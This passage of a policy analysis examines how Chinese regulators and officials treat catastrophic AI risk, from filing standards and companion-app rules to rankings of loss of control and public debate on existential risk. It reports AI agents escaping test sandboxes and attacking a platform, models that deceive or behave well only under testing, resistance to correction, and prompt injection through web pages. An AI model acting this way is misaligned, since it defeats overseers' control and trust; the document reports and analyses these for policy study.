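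### Political control in technical standards

"Authoritarian Innovation", a study published in July 2026, examined how political requirements get into standards like these. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) attributes the study to the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group. The researchers analysed public policy documents and company announcements from 2013 to 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*研究：大陸將政治內容管控嵌入AI模型 全球資訊環境恐受衝擊*).

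Researchers found that the Chinese government had turned political demands into technical requirements at every stage of a model's development, covering training data, data labelling, model behaviour, application testing and content tracing. The aim is to complete political control before a user enters a prompt. The requirements treat material that departs from the Party's account of events as a "content security" risk.

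The filing standard supports much of this account. It requires companies to filter forbidden material out of the training data and to train data labellers to recognise risks. But the account is based on documents, which are better evidence of what the state asks for than of what models do.

HRIC tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It avoided questions about Xi Jinping, the Communist Party and the events of 4 June 1989, and suggested changing the subject, but it gave a detailed answer when asked to evaluate Donald Trump. Chinese rules are a likely cause but may not be the only one. HRIC also reports that Meta's Oversight Board tested ten leading models, including some from outside China. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries and 14% involving more permissive ones.

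The study is also relevant to catastrophic risk, although that is not its subject. China already requires companies to test models before release, keep their question banks up to date and repeat the tests after big changes. Regulators could add weapons or loss of control to these tests without creating a new system. They would have to develop much harder tests, but the lack of a legal framework is unlikely to explain why no such requirement exists.

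### Rules that protect users

China's rules on human-like interaction services, such as AI companions, deal mainly with emotional harm, so political control doesn't explain all of the country's AI regulation. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (AI Safety in China, 2026) compares the final text, which the CAC and four other agencies issued in April 2026, with their December 2025 draft.

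The agencies made the rules stricter for children. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. They need a parent's consent for users under 14 and must provide separate modes for different age groups.

The agencies relaxed the draft's requirements for adults. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user talks about suicide, but the final rules require the company to take "necessary intervention measures" and notify a guardian or emergency contact. The agencies also limited the rules to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", and renamed a chapter on regulating services to include promoting them. AI Safety in China had predicted that the agencies would drop requirements that industry would find hard to meet at scale. This is one of the clearer cases in which concern for industry weakened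 a safety rule, though the risk was not catastrophic.

### The OpenClaw warnings

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people install on their own computers, where it can read files, send messages and run programs for them. It spread quickly in China in early 2026. Its logo is a lobster, so Chinese users called running it "raising lobsters".

The authorities responded within weeks, according to AI Safety in China. On 5 February a vulnerability database under MIIT carried a warning of "relatively high security risks" in some versions of OpenClaw. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, warned that instructions hidden in web pages could trick the agent into leaking data, that plugins could be malicious, and that the agent could misunderstand what its user wanted. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" warning that OpenClaw could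 spread misinformation.

The warnings reached a large audience. The manual's title drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on the CNCERT warning more than 100,000 times. CNCERT then wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud companies and developers. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, running and removing the agent safely.

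The case is evidence that China's security agencies notice more than political dangers. Most of the warnings concerned ordinary security problems, and an agent that misreads its instructions is a small example of the kind of problem that could lead to loss of control. But the ministry responsible for political security added misinformation to the list, and the agencies mainly issued advice. They also acted after the agent had become popular, which fits the broader pattern of regulators responding to events.

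TC260 has since started to work more systematically, with a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats from AI agents and proposes eight new standards. Most of the threats are near-term, such as data leaks and failures that spread from one system to another. According to AI Safety in China, two of the proposed measures, limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, show some concern about loss of control. TC260 wants to work on six of the eight standards within one or two years. There will be no set of duties matching the listed threats until regulators use the standards.

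### What the law does not require

The binding rules don't require tests for help with chemical or biological weapons, or give any independent evaluator continuing access to a model during training. The filing standard covers training, but mainly through a review of the company's technical plans and records. If a company hires an outside agency for the assessment, the agency could do all of its work after training ends.

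The state has some of the tests it would need to regulate AI safety risks, but the filing standard doesn't require companies to take them. In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its AI Safety Benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. However, the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark.

The filing duties apply to services for the public, which makes sense if the main worry is what people might read. The 2025 standard is primarily for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society. This leaves several gaps for catastrophic risk:

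- A developer can use a powerful model internally without filing it. If that model copied itself to outside servers during a test, the accident would happen before the filing rules applied.

- A company can build a model for its own factories or research, or only for customers abroad. The generative AI rules exempt organisations that do not offer a service to the public in China.

- A developer can publish a model's open weights, which lets anyone run and change it. Filing covers the developer's own public chatbot, but it does not control what other people do with their copies.

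Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, argue that open models do not urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capability could change this quickly. According to AI Safety in China's summary, they find that China lacks good ways to assess the risks of open models or track their spread. They propose a permanent assessment centre that would sort models by capability and by how widely they could spread.

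One binding rule does cover AI research. In April 2026 MIIT and nine other institutions issued final measures on AI ethics review. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they begin, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", a condition the final text drops.

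Ethics review could therefore catch a dangerous project that would never become a public chatbot, but how often it will do so is uncertain. An organisation's own committee may carry out the first review, and it would be in a weak position to reject its employer's most important project. CAICT and another state institute plan to write standards for assessing ethical risks and training reviewers. How well the reviews catch dangerous projects will depend heavily on whether these standards cover dangerous capabilities.

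### Is a general AI law coming?

As of December 2026, China has no general AI law. Three groups of legal scholars have proposed one, but their texts have no legal force.

Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have gone furthest on catastrophic risk. In early 2026 they outlined changes for a new version of their model law that would require developers to monitor and assess their AI models, and to take technical measures against catastrophic crises that might result from loss of control or cascading failures. These duties would extend to agents. A group at the China University of Political Science and Law has also called for rules on "extreme" risks, including misuse and loss of control.

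A third proposal, from Nanjing University, is a 13-page "basic law" that would leave the details to later rules. It would ban some uses of AI, including terrorism and harm to national security, and treat others as high-risk. Its clause on systemic risk lists capabilities such as large-scale dissemination and "social mobilization". A regulator could apply the clause to a dangerous model, but much of its wording comes from information control.

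AI Safety in China says the scholars' proposals have made it more likely that any future law would mention extreme risks. It is unclear whether China will pass such a law, and two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against doing so soon. One said that "conditions are not ripe", and the main concern was that a general law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues, in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, that Beijing is already planning a lot of AI regulation. That could come as more separate rules, without a general law.

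### How the state enforces the rules

The fines are small for a large technology company. The amended Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum to 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, for the most serious breaches, such as those that disable critical infrastructure. Alibaba's fine during the earlier crackdown, under a different law, was nearly 2,000 times as large. Losing access to users is a bigger threat, because regulators can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the generative AI rules.

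Regulators do act against services. In June 2025 the CAC reported that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content. The targets included apps that create fake nude images, tools that clone voices without consent, and services that had skipped filing.

Companies also change products before a regulator punishes them. In July 2026, shortly before the rules on human-like services took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their human-like custom agents. Foreign companies have to adapt too. HRIC reports that Apple won approval to launch its AI features in China on condition that it use Alibaba's Qwen model. But all of these cases are about content, consent, filing or emotional harm.

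Enforcement is weaker where a test is costly or hard to design. In a note to its translation of the 2025 standard, CSET wonders how enforceable the stricter measures are, given that Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

Even the political rules have gaps. Since 2017, the Cybersecurity Law has banned content that incites ethnic hatred, and the filing standard lists such content as a political risk. In *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law*, Oliver Lopez, a student at the University of Edinburgh, reports that the models he tested would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian. The standard requires test questions in every language that a service supports, but a chatbot may be able to write in languages that its developer never listed or tested. A future weapons test would have the same weakness if it covered only Chinese and English.

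## How do Chinese officials rank catastrophic AI risk?

Chinese officials have written about catastrophic AI risk since at least 2024, but they seldom compare it with the other dangers they worry about. Two texts come closest to doing so. In November 2025, CAICT, a state think tank, sorted AI risks by priority. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six main risks, starting with political security. In other texts, the best clues to an official's priorities are the order in which the risks appear and what the official wants done about them.

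The table gives eight texts, roughly from the most authoritative to the least. None of them puts a legal duty on an AI developer.

| Text | Who stands behind it | Catastrophic danger, and where it comes | Action asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Xi Jinping | No particular danger | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| World AI Conference speech, July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Loss of control; safety is the second of four points | Keep AI under human control |
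| Arms control white paper, November 2025 | State Council Information Office | AI combined with dual-use chemicals | Human control of weapons; less risk of proliferation |
| Essay on AI dangers, September 2026 | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Attacks on critical infrastructure, after political security | Stronger Party leadership, information control and domestic technology |
| *Qiushi* article, November 2026 | The Party's theory journal | AI whose goals diverge from ours and threaten human survival | Nothing that would slow development |
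| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | TC260 and the cybersecurity emergency team, guided by the CAC | Loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, among nearly 30 risks | Technical safeguards, including emergency stops |
| *Study Times* article, November 2026 | Fu Xiaoqiang, head of a think tank linked to the intelligence services | Biological threats, among several others | Faster laws and a national network to detect risks |
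| AI safety report, November 2025 | CAICT | Loss of control, at medium-to-low priority | Long-term monitoring and technical preparation |

The most authoritative texts tend to be the least detailed. Xi has said that AI should stay under human control, while specialists working under the CAC have described how an AI system might copy itself and what kind of switch could stop it. Chinese leaders often set a general direction and let ministries work out the details, so a vague statement from a leader isn't proof of indifference. But it leaves the ministries free to decide which dangers it covers.

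### What Xi has said about human control

At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi introduced the formula of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which officials have repeated ever since. Planners put it into the Five-Year Plan in March 2026. It appeared again that July in Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?", 2026), a commentary on the *Qiushi* website.

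The formula shows that a phrase from Xi can spread widely through the system, but not which risks worried him. A ministry could use it to justify monitoring for either AI-designed pathogens or viral deepfakes and still be following instructions.

Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 was more specific. Zhong lists its four points in order: openness and innovation, awareness of risk and keeping AI "safe and controllable", exchange between civilisations, and global governance. According to Reuters, in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Xi asked for close attention to both the intrinsic and the derivative risks of AI and said it should "always remain under human control". In Chinese policy writing, intrinsic risks arise inside the technology itself, and derivative risks arise from how people use it. A model that resists correction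 would be an intrinsic risk, and mass unemployment would be a derivative one.

Development therefore came before safety, though safety was still fairly prominent, at second out of four. The promise was also easy to make, since almost any government could agree that people should control AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, promptly endorsed Xi's proposals. The speech matters more as support for officials who want staff or money to work on loss of control. They can now quote the country's leader, whereas before the term appeared only in technical guidance.

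Xi may have gone further on military AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Xi and President Trump had agreed at their meeting in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But neither side put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so the evidence for Xi's side of the agreement is an American official's account. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

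### How runaway AI entered official guidance

The AI Safety Governance Framework covers catastrophic risk more extensively than any other text produced under the CAC. TC260 has published three versions, one each September from 2024 to 2026.

The first version already contained a scenario of AI takeover. It said it could not be ruled out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Reuters reports that version 2.0 added an earlier step, in which the AI goes through a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. This is close to the idea of recursive self-improvement, although a leap could also come from a new training method invented by people. Version 2.0 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the CAC's website later said was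 meant to guard against threats to human survival.

Other documents covered deception by AI. The 2024 filing standard for chatbots warned providers about systems that might deceive people, in the sentence that TC260 later dropped. CAICT's 2025 report treats "alignment resistance" as a frontier risk. The term covers models that resist attempts to make them behave as their developers intend. A model that behaves well only during testing would be a serious case. CAICT added deception to its safety benchmark in February 2026.

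*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes other changes in version 2.0. The drafters warn that extremists and terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. They propose that developers keep sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data. An appendix on trustworthy AI begins by calling for human control, with people having the final say at critical stages and "circuit breakers" or "one-click control" available for extreme situations.

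These remedies only partly address the risks the drafters warn about. A stop button works only if the developer can still reach the system, but in the drafters' scenario the AI has copied itself and acquired resources elsewhere. Filtering the training data also leaves a gap, because the drafters are worried about models that retrieve information from outside sources, and these could look up some of what the developer left out. Version 2.0 treats open weights as a risk because criminals could use them to train "malicious models", but the drafters ask only for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying.

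It is also unclear whose views the framework represents. The contributors came from government-linked technical institutes, universities, research laboratories and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. The framework is therefore good evidence of what Chinese AI specialists think, but weaker evidence of what the Politburo thinks. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official explainer that version 2.0 had brought existential risks "into policy considerations". He counted this among the most important updates, but policymakers can consider these risks without making them a priority.

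Sheehan and Singer think the framework's main audience is domestic, although the first two versions both came with official English translations. The CAC released version 2.0 during its annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than at the UN General Assembly meetings the following week. China used those meetings to present a plan for international cooperation on spreading AI.

Their better argument is that the framework leads to technical standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. The grade would depend on how intelligent a system is, what it does and how widely people use it, so a very capable model could get a high grade even if few people used it. The current filing rules for public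 chatbots do not allow for this.

The order in which China issues standards is some evidence of its priorities, however. By October 2025, standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. These address deception by people and content that the state cannot trace. But a standard for labels is much easier to write than one for self-replication, so the order may partly reflect difficulty. Sheehan and Singer conclude that China gives more weight to the opportunities of AI than to its risks "in both rhetoric and practice", and they expect political content to remain the priority in its binding rules.

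### CAICT's ranking

CAICT's 58-page report on AI safety, published on 24 November 2025, contains the clearest official attempt to compare AI risks. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT judges each risk by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is.

CAICT gives high priority to risks that are severe, likely and already present in current systems. It gives medium priority to data leaks by chatbots in certain industries. It considers the harm relatively small, but the leaks are likely and the technology is mature. Loss of control over AGI and AI becoming self-aware get medium-to-low priority. CAICT rates their severity as very high, but their near-term likelihood as low and the technology as immature. It gives low priority to things such as applications still at the proof-of-concept stage.

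CAICT therefore ranks a chatbot that leaks customer records above a loss of control over an AI system. This is strange if severity counts for much. Suppose a disaster that would kill a million people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in the next few years. The expected toll is a thousand deaths, which is far worse than most data leaks. CAICT's order makes sense only if the chance is much smaller, or if low likelihood pushes a risk down the list almost regardless of the harm. The third criterion pushes loss of control down further. Immature technology is one of the main reasons a loss of control is unlikely soon, so CAICT may be counting the same fact twice.

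The ranking is defensible because the list covers what to govern now, and it may be sensible to write rules for AGI when people know more about what it looks like. In the meantime, CAICT asks for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But this plan relies on having time to react between the first signs of danger and the danger itself. Two months earlier, Framework 2.0 had described a leap in intelligence that nobody expected. If that description is right, a risk could go from medium-to-low priority to an emergency before a standards committee could respond.

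The ranking also came before several small losses of control in existing AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Reuters. By CAICT's own criteria, these incidents should raise its estimate of the likelihood of losing control and move the risk up the list.

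CAICT's tests suggest that cyberattacks are among the dangers it takes most seriously. Alongside the report, it published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, rating two high-risk and nine medium-risk. When people without expertise asked for attack code in plain language, they got working code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT expects AI to enable large-scale automated cyberattacks and has measured how easily current models help with them, so it is attending to one kind of catastrophic risk.

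The report doesn't discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which AI Safety in China finds surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed them in public. CAICT observes that foreign safety tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

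Chen's essay of 13 September 2026 starts with a different worry, political security, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian report that draws on *Newsweek*. Chen fears that hostile forces will use AI models outside Chinese control to spread false and harmful messages. The other five risks he lists are attacks on critical infrastructure, theft of sensitive data by foreign intelligence services, limits on technology exports to China, challenges to the state's control of society, and the use of AI in war.

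Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that the essay doesn't mention human extinction. Loss of control isn't one of the six risks either, although Xi had used the phrase publicly two months earlier.

Chen's concerns still include catastrophic risk, in the form of misuse. According to Reuters, he named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. An AI-assisted attack that shut down a national power grid would be a catastrophe. But Chen describes the danger as coming from abroad, and his remedies, more domestic technology and tighter information control, reflect that. They might protect China from an American model, but they wouldn't make a Chinese laboratory check whether its own model could be used for such an attack, or whether it would shut down when ordered to.

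As an intelligence chief, Chen can be expected to put foreign enemies first, so his list may not reflect the government's priorities. But the Five-Year Plan also puts political security first among national security concerns, and Chen outranks the people at TC260 and CAICT who write about runaway AI.

CAICT and Chen both rank loss of control low, but for different reasons. CAICT expects the danger to come late, a forecast that a government with no interest in political control could also make. Chen's ranking is based much more on the priority of Party rule. More incidents like the one at Hugging Face should change officials' minds if most of them think like CAICT, but if they think like Chen, the incidents may only convince them that foreign AI is dangerous.

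### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

The strongest official warning appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026. According to jacquesthibs, the article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and could threaten human survival. In English, the term usually means recursive self-improvement that continues until AI far surpasses people. The Chinese phrase (智能爆发) is less definite, and some Chinese readers take it to mean an "intelligence burst", which needn't involve recursive self-improvement. But the article's point about goals almost certainly describes misaligned AI. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

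Some of the journal's own publications had recently taken a calmer view. In June *Red Flag Manuscript*, a periodical that appears on the *Qiushi* website, carried Yang Jianlei's essay *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026). Yang described panic about machines replacing humans as a kind of fog that could lead to strategic misjudgment, and grouped it with blind faith that algorithms can solve everything. He sees AI as a tool of production with no will or values of its own, and thinks China's task is to develop it. On 15 July *Qiushi* itself printed *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026; "Let technology always remain a human tool"), a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping.

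Zhong's commentary came nine days later, after the attack on Hugging Face, and its tone was different. He compared OpenAI's agents to a student who breaks out of an exam room and searches the teacher's office for the answers. He explained philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips turns the Earth into them. He also quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI escapes control completely at 10% to 20%, and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk.

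Zhong nevertheless insisted that people should keep developing and using AI while speeding up its governance. He blamed the accident on the American preference for letting the market lead, said the European Union's strict rules were bad for innovation, and presented China's approach as a sensible middle course. Kimi K3's escape from the British sandbox a few weeks later makes that portrayal harder to believe.

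There is some evidence that the November article signals a change of policy. Five months earlier, a publication in the *Qiushi* group had called such fears a fog, while the November article warned about human survival. The article followed Xi's remarks on human control, and the editors of a Party theory journal are unlikely to have printed such a warning by mistake. Other officials have also been asking for action. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was accelerating research on broader AI legislation.

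A sceptic could read the article as only the journal's opinion. Party journals can print a range of views on subjects that the leadership hasn't settled, and Yang's essay suggests that they do. The article doesn't call for slower AI development. It also appeared three days before Xi met Trump, with AI on the agenda, so expressing concern about human survival may have served a diplomatic purpose.

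An article that followed on 26 November slightly favours the sceptics. Fu Xiaoqiang, president of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, wrote about national security on the front page of *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School. He argued that "technology runs ahead and institutions lag behind" and told officials to prepare for the worst, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026). The article would have been a natural place to take up the warning, but the AI dangers he named were deepfakes, manipulation of what people think, and biased algorithms, which he feared could damage social trust and interfere with the state's decisions.

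Fu also proposed a national network that would use AI to watch for technological, cyber, financial and biological threats in real time. Such a network might well give early warning of an engineered pathogen. It would also give the security services a great deal of new information about people who pose no threat. Its designers would have to trust AI systems to report dangers that AI systems had caused.

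The November article probably serves as permission to discuss existential risk. Officials and scholars who want to do so can now cite the Party's own journal, but they haven't been told to do anything about the risk.

### How much of this carries any duty

Catastrophic AI risk clearly appears in Chinese official texts, and it has become more prominent. In 2024, a technical committee's guidance included AI takeover as a scenario. By the end of 2026, Xi had spoken of loss of control and *Qiushi* had written about human survival. The two texts that rank risks still place catastrophic risk low or omit it, though neither is a ranking by the top leadership. Officials may be giving it more attention partly because the technology became much more dangerous over the same two years.

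Officials have strengthened their language on catastrophic risk much faster than they have added duties for developers. The closest thing to such a duty is in the guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026. The agencies tell developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and want users to keep the final say over its decisions. They also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and software flaws. Reuters calls the guidelines more specific rules, but reports no penalty for ignoring them and no test that an agent must pass. "Operational loss of control" could also cover an agent that deletes a customer's files by mistake, and most developers will probably prepare for that case.

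Weapons have received even less attention. The arms control white paper of November 2025 seems to be the first central government policy document to highlight the danger of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses. AI Safety in China notes that the white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters don't cover risks from AI. China had just co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, so the drafters may have wanted to publicize that work. The white paper sets out foreign policy and places no requirements on AI developers.

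The stronger proposals come from experts. At the November 2025 World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, a committee published a report on AI risks, including threats to human survival. About 40 Chinese and foreign specialists contributed, proposing emergency procedures that would let countries suspend dangerous experiments and stop the use of a model. The official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

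Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants a law giving the central government that power. In an essay described by AI Safety in China, he proposes a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily halt the development or use of a specific high-risk AI technology, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Chinese regulators can already take a chatbot offline for breaking content rules. Zhou's proposal would also cover models still in training, when a dangerous capability would first appear. He acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

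## How much public discussion of existential risk is there in China, and what limits it?

Zhou Hui is among the Chinese academics who discuss dangerous AI in public. Most of the others are senior scientists or policy scholars, and some advise the government. The discussion is open but small. Chan observed in September 2026 that neither China's political leaders nor the founders of its AI companies were warning that superhuman AI could end humanity, and that the idea wasn't part of Chinese tech culture. *Qiushi* has since printed such a warning, but Chinese AI workers still haven't spoken out as much as American ones. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government for rules to slow AI development, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026).

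### Who talks about it

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has said for years that AI could cause human extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at everything), collects several of his statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In 2023 Zeng signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. That July he told the UN Security Council that people had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. In 2024 he said that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants.

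Zeng later reached a much larger Chinese audience. On 9 January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published a dialogue between him and Peng Fei, one of its commentators, on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. According to the English excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng thinks superintelligence would differ from every earlier tool because it might think for itself. He thinks that if its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could make the error catastrophic.

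Zeng also expects that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of teaching values to AI, will fail. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Zeng believes we couldn't understand many of a superintelligence's thoughts, and people can't reliably rate what they don't understand.

His remedy is less convincing. He hopes that AI will develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, though he admits that this is an "ideal vision". Nobody knows how to build such an AI, or how to tell real altruism from a good imitation. His simpler, practical advice is to slow down a bit and lay a solid foundation for safety first.

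In June 2025 Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, warned that large models would deceive people once the models became intelligent enough, and he asked for more attention to existential risks. A month later Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned at the World AI Conference that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to the *Special Edition* from Concordia AI, the consultancy behind the newsletter AI Safety in China. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, has urged China and the United States to rebuild trust to deal with existential risks together.

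Others talk more about institutions than about extinction. MIRI lists Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, among the experts who have expressed concern about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI. But in the remark it quotes, from an April 2026 panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders, he complains that international agreements on AI are fragmented and not effective enough. Zhou Bowen runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he asked it to anticipate frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. Frontier risks could include loss of control, but also much milder problems.

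Yao, Xue and Zhou also sat on the steering committee for Casper and Mindermann's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report on AI safety research, with Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua and Western scientists well known for speaking about existential risk, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. All of them took part as individuals. Joining the committee is good evidence that a scientist takes AI safety seriously, but it is weaker evidence of a fear of extinction than Zeng's signature. Leading Chinese figures also signed a "Shanghai Consensus" on AI safety in July 2025.

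Discussion of existential risk has spread to other disciplines. In 2025 an international relations scholar at Tongji University argued that China should treat existential risk from AI as a national security issue, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. This could be a shrewd argument in a system that gives national security so much weight, but it might also put agencies that care most about political security in charge of the issue. An expert at a leading national security think tank has also warned that humans could lose control of AI, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

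Philosophers have also joined the discussion. In late 2025, Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University published an article on superintelligence in *Social Sciences in China* (中国社会科学), a prominent academic journal. He disputes the idea that AI will progress smoothly from today's narrow tools to general intelligence and then superintelligence, and expects breaks such as the change from a tool to an agent that acts for itself. If he is right, experience with today's chatbots will be a poor guide to later systems, which is a problem for anyone who plans to watch and prepare, as CAICT does. In July 2026, Yang and his colleagues produced a Fudan report on risk and ethics in an age of superintelligence for a forum at the World AI Conference.

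Chinese experts understand the danger. Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks of AI but differ in how they frame and rank them. Tse's work depends on cooperation between the two groups, so he has some reason to stress what they share. But the statements of Zeng, Yao and Zheng would fit into an American debate.

### Is the subject censored?

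The Party is very unlikely to have simply banned the subject. The *People's Daily* would not have printed the dialogue with Zeng if the Party had forbidden talk of superintelligence that escapes human control. Chinese readers can also find American warnings. On 10 September 2026 Guangming Online, a state news site, carried a *Global Times* report that three researchers at Anthropic feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The report's headline used the phrase "doomsday warning". According to Chan, Chinese state media also widely covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

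*China Daily* has printed several pieces on the subject. Walsh's *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?* (2025), a column published in July, discusses existential warnings. Xu's *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (2026), published the following February, covers a Washington seminar on a major international report on AI safety. These pieces are weaker evidence than the *People's Daily* dialogue and the *Global Times* report, which both appeared in Chinese. *China Daily* publishes mainly in English and for foreigners, so editors may allow material there that they would keep from a domestic audience.

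But these articles are limited as evidence, because a Chinese newspaper could print them without criticising the government. The *Global Times* report was about American researchers and an American company, so it could also serve as a story about American recklessness. Zeng's dialogue was more general. He said that countries with advanced AI, which would include China, had a greater responsibility to prevent reckless development, but the published excerpts name no Chinese company or policy that should change. He also praised China's plan for global AI governance.

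A Chinese scientist would test the censors' tolerance more by writing in the domestic press that DeepSeek should stop training its next model, or that the AI+ targets are dangerous. Censors may treat a call for public protest differently from either of these. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers fear, among other things, that AI could set off a mass movement that could topple the Party. They might also worry that a campaign against AI could become such a movement.

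Published articles also don't rule out quieter censorship. Censors may have deleted posts about existential risk, or told editors how prominently to cover it, without leaving any trace in what was published. Leaked press instructions or a collection of deleted posts would be much better evidence, and for now the question remains open. China Media Project argues that the Party's goals for AI seriously constrain scientists as well as companies. Such constraints need not involve censorship of the topic, because scientists who depend on the state for jobs, laboratories and seats on advisory committees have good reasons to choose their words carefully.

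### What surveys show

*How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024), the most detailed survey on the subject, surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, China's two leading universities, between 18 and 20 April 2024. Many of its questions are modelled on American polls, so the results can be compared, although only some of the wording matches.

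| Question | Chinese students, 2024 | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Should the world pause large-scale AI for at least six months? | 35% yes, 43% no | 58–61% yes, 19–23% no (YouGov, 2023) |
| Will AI do more good than harm? | 80% yes, 7% no | 35% saw more benefits than harms (Ipsos, 2022) |
| Could AI threaten the human race? | 17% yes, 64% no | 44% thought extinction from AI very or somewhat likely (YouGov, 2023) |
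| Will AI one day be more intelligent than people? | 50% yes, 33% no | 67% thought it at least moderately likely (Rethink Priorities, 2023) |
| Do you worry about AI's effects on your daily life? | 31% worried, 49% not much | 72% worried little or not at all (Rethink Priorities, 2023) |
| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% yes, 6% no | 70% yes, 21% no (Rethink Priorities, 2023) |

The students were clearly less worried about extinction than the Americans in the YouGov poll. When Corvino and Li asked them to rank the likely causes of human extinction, they put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But American adults also put AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question. On worry about daily life, where Corvino and Li used the exact American wording, a larger share of Americans than of students were unconcerned.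 So the gap between the countries depends a good deal on which question is asked.

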